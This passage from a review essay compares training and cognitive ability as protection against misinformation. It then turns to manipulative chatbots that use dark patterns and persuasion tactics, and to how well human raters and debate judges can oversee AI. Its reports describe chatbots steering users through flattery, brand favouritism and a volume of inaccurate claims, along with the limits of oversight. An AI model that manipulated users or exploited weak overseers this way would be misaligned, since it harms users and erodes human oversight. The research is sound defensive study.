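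Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the course with ability among 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | .22 |
| Political knowledge | .22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |
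| Taking the course | .17 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .49 |

Intelligence seems to matter slightly more than the course, but the two correlations are not directly comparable. People either took the course or didn't, whereas intelligence varies by degrees. If half of the forecasters took the course, a correlation of .17 means that they were ahead of the others by

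d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.34 ÷ 0.985 = 0.35

standard deviations. One extra standard deviation of intelligence was worth only 0.22. By the same conversion as for prebunking, the course therefore matches an intelligence gap of about 1.6 standard deviations (0.35 ÷ 0.22). Working in a team, which came with its own advice on how to collaborate, matches 2.9.

Those gaps are too large for the general public, because the forecasters were unusually able. Everyone had a degree, and their average CRT score of 2.10 out of 3 was close to the 2.18 of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If their intelligence scores were only 70% as spread out as the public's, the 1.6 would shrink to 1.1. Random error in the tests makes the true figure a little lower. So the course was worth roughly one standard deviation of intelligence, compared with about 0.7 standard deviations of CRT scores for prebunking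 and judging truth. This estimate also rests partly on a real intelligence test, Raven's matrices, which was included in the combined score.

Ability became less important as the tournament went on. Scores on Raven's matrices correlated at .22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only .10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would fall if practice can partly make up for lower ability. That interpretation is reasonable, but the later questions were about different events, and luck may have played a larger part in them.

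The benefits of training and ability seem to be roughly additive in forecasting too. In the first year there was some sign that more able people gained less from one of the courses, but in the next three years ability made no clear difference to how much people gained from training.

### A game and a video about cognitive biases

IARPA also paid for training against cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgement. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two forms of this training, a game and a video. In the game, which took about an hour, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions designed to bring out their biases. After each level, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their own decisions had been and did practice problems. The half-hour video, which used actors, explained the same biases and how to avoid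 them but gave no practice or feedback.

Two experiments each covered three biases. In the first, 243 people completed the training and 196 took another test eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the training and 192 took another test 12 weeks later. The table shows how far each bias fell from its pre-training level, in standard deviations.

| | Game: straight after | Game: 8 or 12 weeks | Video: straight after | Video: 8 or 12 weeks |
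|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others (bias blind spot) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Blaming character for what circumstances explain | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Favouring evidence that fits one's theory (confirmation bias) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Staying too close to the first number seen (anchoring) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
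| Judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These effects are much larger than those of prebunking, but the two aren't comparable. The experiments had no untrained group, so the figures include any improvement that came from taking a similar test before. People also knew what the tests were about. Someone who has just been told that everybody underestimates their own bias can easily give a more modest answer about themselves without becoming less biased.

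The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other. In the first experiment, the video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. Viewers' scores on a recognition test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. But the game reduced overall bias by 46%, and the video by only 19%. Fransen and colleagues had argued that recognising manipulation is different from resisting it, and the same seems to be true of people's own biases.

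Feedback may explain why the bias game beat a video even though the inoculation games have shown no clear advantage straight after training. The bias game showed players their own mistakes, whereas *Bad News* doesn't tell players how well they judge the news. The bias game also took twice as long as the video, which could account for some of the difference.

Players learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles. The game covered three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test. Straight after the game, the three forms that players had not practised had fallen about as much as the others (0.79 and 0.78), and they were still 0.65 lower eight weeks later.

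### Biases that intelligence barely predicts

Some of these biases are almost as common among intelligent people as among everyone else. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many well-known biases, including anchoring, had no correlation with cognitive ability. Later studies found that CRT scores were unrelated to anchoring and to the bias blind spot. Both biases fell after Morewedge's training and were still lower two or three months later. If ability has almost no link with a bias, even a modest training effect reduces that bias more than any realistic advantage in ability would.

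But intelligence does seem to be some help against bias in general. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tend to score higher on tests of rational thinking.

The design of the test explains much of this disagreement. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Suppose half of a group rates meat labelled "75% lean" and the other half rates meat labelled "25% fat". The first half will probably rate it higher. Nobody has seen both labels, so even a very clever person has no particular reason to suspect that the wording matters. Someone who saw both could work out that they mean the same thing.

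Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave 1,706 people statistical problems in which ability clearly mattered. One was about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stanovich and West had found this error to be unrelated to ability, but in this study people saw both statements in the same list. Across all the problems, people who got none of the three CRT items right solved 42%, and those who got all three right solved 70%.

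Lawson and colleagues also tested whether telling people to think harder helps them do better. People told to reflect on each problem solved 61.6% of the problems, while those given no special instructions solved 58.9%. This small difference was statistically significant in only one of several analyses. Telling people to answer quickly had a larger effect, lowering the figure to 52.2%.

Thinking for longer may not help someone who doesn't know the rule that a problem requires. Lawson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of each rule with two easy questions, at least a day before the main test. One question asked whether a car is more likely to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. With CRT scores, numeracy, education and knowledge of the other rules held constant, each correct answer multiplied the odds of solving a harder problem of the same type by about 1.8. Two correct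 answers therefore multiplied the odds by 3.2, while getting all three CRT items right instead of none multiplied them by only 1.4.

This comparison favours the rules, because the easy questions were so similar to the harder ones, and nobody was taught anything. It still suggests why a short lesson can make as much difference as a large gap in ability, since the lesson can supply a rule that a clever person may never have learned. Knowing the rule helped people with high CRT scores slightly more, as the multiplier of 1.8 was about 9% larger for each additional CRT item answered correctly. If lessons worked in the same way, able people would gain a little more from them, but the forecasting results show no such pattern.

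### A decision that students did not know was a test

People may apply a lesson when a questionnaire reminds them of it but forget it when they have a real decision to make. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this with students at a French business school in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. The school offered the students the game about confirmation bias as free training. Separately, the students had to decide in one of their courses whether a motor-racing team should enter a race despite a risk of engine failure.

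The researchers had based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, which seemed to follow no clear pattern. Another, with a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The potential winnings made racing tempting, so someone who looked only for evidence in its favour would probably race.

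Of the 182 students who had played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played. The abstract reports this as a 29% reduction, but these percentages give a reduction of about 19%. Neither grades nor scores on the CRT or the GMAT (a business school admission test) predicted the decision.

This is one of the few results in which training clearly helped with a real task and ability didn't, but there are reasons to be cautious about both findings. Students chose when to play, so the groups were not random, and those who played early had higher CRT scores. Sellier and colleagues controlled for this, and also found a larger difference among students who played within three days before or after the case (48.0% compared with 72.7%). These checks make it less likely that the difference arose because better students played earlier. The absence of a link with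 ability is less convincing. The students averaged well over 2 out of 3 on the CRT, and a single yes-or-no decision is a crude measure of judgement, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

It is also uncertain how long the benefit lasted. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had played up to 11 days earlier (56.8% chose to race) and those who had played six or seven weeks earlier (63.2%). But the later group had only 57 students. A rough calculation puts that group's advantage over untrained students at 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 24, so the effect may have lasted, shrunk or disappeared.

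### When does a short lesson help?

The forecasting course gave people a clue that was often much better than their first impression. For example, forecasters might be asked whether a president will leave office within three months, when presidents in similar positions do so 5% of the time. Someone who has been following a dramatic news story might say 30%. If the true chance is 5%, that person can expect a Brier score of 0.22. Someone who looks up the past rate and says 5% can expect a better score, 0.095, without any special insight into politics.

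Manipulation techniques are usually a weaker clue, because credible texts often contain them too. If a clue is only weakly related to truth, a short lesson on it can't do much to improve people's judgement of truth, however well they learn it.

People also need to find out when they are wrong. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, give good probabilities for rain but are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Intelligence analysts often make predictions too vague to score, and, as Mellers and colleagues describe, they may hear mainly about their most embarrassing mistakes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused analysts of missing the signs of a threat, which gave them a reason to raise the alarm more often, until their wrong conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave them a reason to raise it less often.

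In signal detection terms, such criticism can shift response bias (c) without improving discrimination (d′). Training that shows people mostly fake news could have the same effect, which may be why suspicion rose less when *Bad News* players also did feedback exercises.

Forecasters also had the advantage of being able to look for more evidence. People who revised their forecasts often were the most accurate, but this link disappeared when Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast. Revising therefore seems to have helped because it let people use later news, though the most committed forecasters probably also revised more. Team members shared articles and challenged one another's reasons. But in most prebunking experiments, people have to judge a post from its wording and what they already know.

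A habit of checking outside evidence should also be harder for a manipulator to defeat. Someone who knows which techniques a course teaches can leave them out of a message, but can't change how often similar predictions have come true. However, none of the forecasting or bias studies included an opponent trying to mislead people, and an opponent could interfere with the checking too. Someone selling a risky investment might compare it with ten similar funds that did well and leave out the forty that closed. The comparison would protect buyers only if they found the missing funds themselves.

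## Does the training hold up against an AI that converses?

Most prebunking studies use posts and headlines that don't change in response to the reader. A chatbot can answer objections and try another argument if one fails. It can also mix steering with real help, so someone planning a holiday may get a dozen useful answers and one that favours a particular hotel. That person has to divide their attention between planning the holiday and spotting the manipulation techniques they have learned about.

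Conversation makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in Britain either chat with a model about a political issue or read a 200-word message it had written. The chat moved opinions 41% further than the message with GPT-4o and 52% further with GPT-4.5. The average chat lasted nine minutes, so some of the difference may come from people spending longer with the arguments. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

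Chatbots can also change what people buy. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed such products first, compared with 61.2% when it promoted them. Most people kept their choice even after the researchers explained what the chatbot had done, so a defence that comes after the decision may be too late.

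### Lessons before the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of prebunking against a chatbot. In the study, 150 Americans planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation on social media. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their interests. It might flatter the user, favour one brand, claim to have human memories, introduce an unrequested topic or encourage something harmful. Each of these replies led to a decision. In one, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings.

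Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing, but an animated dog beside the chat barked whenever a separate model detected a dark pattern. The dog also asked a question about the exchange, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing. The last group had no help. Everyone could flag suspicious messages.

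| | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered decisions that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning with a compulsory answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80% of people flagged no manipulative messages, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = .059). Some people may have noticed more than they flagged, since they were busy with a task and gained nothing by flagging.

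Both briefings reduced how often people followed the chatbot by about 12 percentage points, but neither reduction was statistically significant (p = .073 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons). Each group had only 30 people, so this is weak evidence that briefings don't work. Combining the two briefed groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points for the reduction, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution, but the briefings probably helped a little, at least immediately afterwards.

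Skill at telling real news from fake, which both training and cognitive ability are supposed to improve, did not seem to help people much against the chatbot. People who did better on a 20-item test of misinformation susceptibility flagged slightly more manipulative messages (r = .19) but followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else (r = −.07). With 150 people, the second result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The test does not measure cognitive ability, and people took it after the chats, which could have affected their scores.

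Across the different patterns, too, recognising manipulation did not always mean resisting it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories most often (14%), yet they accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Following the chatbot is only a rough measure of harm, because some of those suggestions may have been sensible. A restaurant can be a good choice even if the chatbot falsely claims to remember eating there. The hotel is a clearer case because people could check the price and ratings themselves.

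A different kind of lesson teaches people about the persuader. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, learn to answer questions by imitating examples, and then pick the better of two acceptable answers, as a model does when developers train it on human preferences. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

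Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and labelled some of them "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of people would be persuaded without the game, about 37% would be persuaded after playing it. The result only just reached significance (p = .045), and participants knew that no real money would change hands.

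Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so the game may simply have made people harder to persuade in general. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgement. Among those who agreed to pay, players gave more than the control group to the charity (an average of $71.81 vs. $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 vs. $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the people who agreed may have differed between the groups.

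It is also unclear why the game worked. Players rated their own understanding of AI more highly, but this did not explain their greater resistance. Education had no detectable link with being persuaded, though it is a poor proxy for cognitive ability.

A chatbot can also be the trainer. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built one that presents misconceptions about a topic, such as dental hygiene, and helps the user refute them. Each of the 61 people in the analysis used it for one topic. For the other three topics, they read an essay supporting the true belief, wrote their own refutations or had no training. They then read an essay arguing against the true belief and rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale.

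Certainty fell by 0.50 points after the chatbot training and by 2.18 with no training. That difference was significant, but the overall test of the four conditions was not (p = .09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the benefit of the chatbot was only 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.38. The ranking of the conditions also depends on the starting point. From before the training to after the attack, certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and by 0.54 with the supportive essay, though this difference was not significant.

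Because the attack was a fixed essay, even a clear success would have been weak evidence that the training protects people against persuasive AI. The essay also used the same misconceptions that people had just practised refuting, the situation in which McGuire's original method worked best.

### Warnings during the conversation

In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the dismissible warning was the only help that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Half of the people without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. People who got the warning did not flag noticeably more messages or report more awareness of manipulation, so a warning may change people's decisions without teaching them to recognise manipulation.

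Making people write an answer seemed to weaken the warning, but the difference between the two versions was not significant (p = .194). The study also doesn't show that live warnings work better than a briefing, because the gap between them was about 6 points, with a rough 95% interval from −3 to 15.

The warnings were also often misplaced. The detector raised an average of about 13 alarms per person in the dismissible-warning group, about four of them at replies where the researchers had not planned a dark pattern. The compliance figures cover only the steered decisions, so they don't measure whether false alarms also made people reject good advice.

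*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a more elaborate kind of live warning. In its main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply they received carried a tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve, and a running summary counted the tactics used so far.

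People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. This is a large effect, but people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The experiment also tested the interface only as a whole. The opening notice might have caused most of the reduction, in which case the detailed explanations of tactics would add little.

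The conversations suggest that people made limited use of what they learned. People with the interface went along with the chatbot without resistance in about 40% of their messages. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% and asked for sources or proof in only 1.1%. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more (r = .28), although those who already agreed with the chatbot had less reason to resist.

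The interface also used information that no ordinary user would have. The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When the developers had another model label replies from the text alone, it agreed with human coders little more often than chance would produce (κ between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The human coders agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

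Coders in the other experiment agreed much better on whether a reply contained a dark pattern (0.78), probably because there were only five patterns and the chatbot was instructed to make them obvious. Automatic warnings may therefore be most reliable when the manipulation is obvious, which is when people need them least. In interviews during the development of DISARM, people who had already noticed the manipulation saw less reason to open the explanations.

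### When the persuasion consists of facts

Technique training and most of these live warnings are designed to catch tricks, but a persuasive chatbot may not need any. In experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than that basic one, and tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average.

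The researchers also counted checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the explanation more directly by limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages. They compared the AI with elite debaters, including world champions, some of whom had prepared by practising against it and studying its replies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than the prepared debaters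 did. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, that advantage disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Shorter messages leave less room for every kind of persuasion, so the result suggests that volume matters but doesn't show that facts in particular made the difference. The slower AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. Limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies would therefore weaken its influence, perhaps by a third, but not remove it.

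In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed for the greatest persuasion, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. This amounts to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

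The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across the whole study, inaccurate claims were not linked to greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

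This is a serious problem for technique-based inoculation. Someone who has learned to spot scapegoating and false dichotomies may find neither in a list of 20 statistics. The list may still mislead because some numbers are wrong or because the model left out everything on the other side. Even someone who has had a lesson on cherry-picking may not notice the omission. The DeepMind experiments also support this concern, since instructing a model to use manipulative cues did not make it significantly more influential.

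The objection applies most clearly to arguments about policy. Flattery and one-sided descriptions may matter more when people want personal advice or are choosing a hotel. The two experiments with live warnings cannot settle this, because neither included a chatbot that pursued the same goals without the tactics.

Some AI persuasion may not call for a defence. If a model gives people accurate and relevant facts they did not know, it is reasonable for them to change their minds. A defence that blocked this would look successful in an experiment that measured only how far opinions moved.

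### Warnings about motive and prompts to check

A warning that a chatbot may have been set up to persuade should help even when its messages contain no recognisable trick. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model about politics, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. The model then argued against each participant's initial opinion, or in a random direction if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

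The warning reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Also telling some people which side the model was instructed to argue for did not help significantly more than the general warning alone. Both experiments measured opinions straight after the chat, so they do not show how long the protection lasts.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. The warning reduced opinion change by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which gives a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise. The protection could also be larger, because some of the change that the warning failed to prevent may have been extreme answers drifting back towards the middle.

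It is surprising that a single paragraph had this much effect, because the threat booster tested by Maertens and his co-authors also warned people without explaining any techniques, and it did not improve their recognition of manipulation. The tasks differ, though, because people don't need to know what a technique looks like, as they do when recognising one, to give less weight to a speaker who may have an agenda.

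That may also be why simpler labels have done less well. Fan and colleagues cite research by Gallegos and others (2025) and Williams-Ceci and others (2026) in which messages remained persuasive even when labelled as AI-generated or potentially biased. Knowing that a machine wrote a message gives the reader little reason to think it one-sided. This doesn't explain why labels about bias also failed, but a label on a single message may be easier to ignore than an explanation just before a conversation.

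Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI (0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). This is reassuring, but the warning may have made people more resistant to the model's arguments in general (a change in response bias, in signal detection terms) without making them better at telling good arguments from bad ones (discrimination). The model was always trying to persuade them, and nobody tested whether the warning also made them resist a model that was giving balanced information.

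A prompt to check claims could do more for discrimination, because it sends people to evidence outside the conversation. Checking every claim is unrealistic when a model makes 22 in a few minutes, but checking a few can still help. If 29.7% of the claims are false, someone who checks three at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one false claim (1 − 0.703³), and someone who checks five has an 83% chance. In an average conversation, where 16% of claims are inaccurate, three checks would find one about 41% of the time. Finding a false claim would be a good reason to trust the rest less, though it would not show that the model's conclusion was wrong.

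Few DISARM users asked for proof, so people seem unlikely to check without a reminder. The hotel decision is the closest these experiments come to testing whether a reminder helps. Participants could check the ratings, and far fewer chose the worse hotel after a live warning. But this test involved only one easily checked fact and groups of 30.

Checking claims also works less well when a model is accurate but selective. Someone who looks up three claims and finds them all true may become more confident in a one-sided case. It would be better to ask someone else what the model has left out. In the DISARM experiment, 5.5% of users' messages asked for other perspectives, but the users were asking the same chatbot that was trying to manipulate them.

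## What would each defence do for people who judge AI output?

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers and use the ratings to train the models. Approving a misleading answer can therefore train the model to give more answers like it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than the rater. For example, a rater may be unable to tell from a program's code whether it will run.

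Headlines are short and mostly concern public events, whereas an overseer may have to follow a long argument in a field they have never studied. Headline experiments also tend to include many false items, but most of a model's answers may be sound, and UK AISI points out that people struggle to stay attentive when looking for rare failures. Some tasks may be too hard for any rater. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), human approval does not indicate that work on such tasks is correct.

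In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and the overseer's job is to decide which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so a judge who knows little about the subject can still find the truth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence on debate comes from experiments.

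### Fifty manipulative answers in a thousand

Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 answers, 50 of which are manipulative. The table applies the hit and false-alarm rates from the imaginary course used earlier to introduce signal detection theory.

| | Manipulative answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course (70% hits, 30% false alarms) | 35 | 285 | 10.9% |
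| After, more suspicion only (80%, 42%) | 40 | 399 | 9.1% |
| After, better judgement (80%, 30%) | 40 | 285 | 12.3% |

If the course only makes the overseer more suspicious, they catch five more manipulative answers and flag 114 more sound ones, or about 23 for each extra catch. Checking the 119 extra flagged answers at 20 minutes each would take about 40 hours. That could still be worthwhile where missing a manipulative answer does more than 23 times as much harm as flagging a sound one, but few everyday answers are that dangerous.

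False alarms do more harm when ratings go into training unchecked. A rater who has learned to distrust appeals to authority may mark down an answer for citing the right medical guideline, and the model may then learn to leave such citations out.

In a debate, extra suspicion makes no difference if it applies equally to both sides, because the judge still has to choose one of them. The judge chooses correctly when the wrong side seems more dubious than the right one, and the area under the ROC curve measures how often that happens if impressions of the two sides vary independently. The overseer in the table would pick the right side about 77% of the time before the course, 77% if the course only made them more suspicious, and 83% if it improved their judgement.

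Realistic gains are smaller than the one in the last row. A training effect of 0.20 standard deviations would raise d′ by 0.10 to 0.14, based on the spread of scores in the two studies by Hubeny and colleagues. With false alarms held at 30%, the overseer would catch about 37 of the 50 manipulative answers instead of 35. An overseer scoring one standard deviation higher on the CRT would catch between 37 and 40, depending on whether the estimate comes from Hubeny and colleagues or from the pooled American data. These figures assume that results for headlines and short statements also apply to AI answers, which may not be true.

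### What experiments with human judges have found

No published oversight experiment seems to have tested inoculation or given its judges a full intelligence test. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes exposing people to AI failures so that they learn to resist them, and *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that repeated practice at judging AI-written content may work as inoculation. The existing experiments mostly compare ways of presenting a model's arguments, but they also give some hints about the effects of practice, feedback and skill.

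The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate on the claim they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after) with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

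The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges still did not do very well. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Each person judged only one debate, so they had no chance to learn from their mistakes.

Judges with more practice have done much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks, then took the main test without feedback. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives their accuracy as 88% with debate and 60% without help.

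In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) told judges the correct answer after every debate. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for one answer.

Practice may not explain the difference in results, because the tasks also differed. In both earlier studies, the questions were about a story that the judge had not read, and the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it. Carro's judges had no such evidence. None of the three studies was designed to compare practised judges with beginners, so we can't tell from them how much the practice helped.

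Michael and colleagues also found large differences in skill. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Some of this was probably luck, since a judge with average accuracy would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time. Most of the 19 participants were members of a university debating team, so the study provides little evidence about how such people compare with ordinary raters.

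### Why judges choose the wrong side

Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that judges got wrong, about 24, and recorded one or more reasons for each mistake. In 38% of these debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's mistaken intuition. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in only 8%, or about two debates.

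A course on manipulation techniques would mainly help with those two, though it might also make judges warier of arguments that merely feel right. A rule requiring one more round of debate might do more. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the honest debater had no chance to reply. In 46% of the mistakes, however, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and a better judge could have done little about that.

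AI debaters don't seem to use many emotional tricks either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two models debated claims about COVID-19. Their most common strategy was to present conflicting evidence, which they did for about two-thirds of the claims. They rarely told stories, encouraged empathy or tried to build rapport. A judge trained to notice emotional language would have found little of it and still had to decide whose evidence was better.

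The researchers selected the 68 judges in that study from a pool of 650 people for their beliefs about COVID-19, not for their skill. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy was more dangerous. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one ended up wrong about half the time.

### Do better reasoners make better overseers?

There is a strong argument that ability should help. An able overseer can work out which claim a conclusion depends on and notice when the conclusion does not follow. A list of manipulation techniques does not help people check a calculation or find a gap in a proof. Experiments with AI judges offer some indirect support. Khan and colleagues found that more capable judges were better at identifying the right side, whichever models were debating.

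*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from people. In the first of its two studies, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from the model GPT-3.5. The model's own answers were right for three of each person's four questions. Participants then took several reasoning tests.

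Accuracy correlated with numeracy (.25) and with a test of logical deduction (.15), but had no significant link with a second version of the CRT. In the survey of 2,622 Americans, numeracy also had a correlation of .25 with judging headlines, so a typical training effect would again equal the difference associated with about 0.8 standard deviations of numeracy.

But the correlation among overseers is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about .11 to .38, and numeracy no longer predicted the results in the regression models. However, four questions are too few to measure anyone's skill well, which would make the link look weaker than it is. The score also reflected more than how well people evaluated the AI model, since someone who copied its answer every time would have scored 75%, above the actual average of 71%.

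The second study suggests that the way overseers work can hide differences in their ability. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had completed a trial task conscientiously. For each of 48 questions, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes and then gave their own. The model was right 75% of the time and the freelancers 73% to 74%. Another ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others got 50% and 58%.

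If people answered the 48 questions independently, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten who worked alone, but only 4 to 6 among those who saw the AI answer. This is probably because most of the 106 ended up agreeing with the model, so their scores were close to its own.

Ten people are too few to settle this, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But if the pattern is real, a company that shows able overseers the model's answer first may lose much of the benefit of their ability. It would do better to let them research a question before they see the answer. A paid trial on real questions might also identify good overseers more reliably than a reasoning test, because it measures the skill the company wants.

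Hiring for ability is also limited because people's ability stays about the same while models improve. An advantage that helps with this year's model may not be enough for the next one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes research on four oversight games, including debate. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

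### When a model learns what its judges look for

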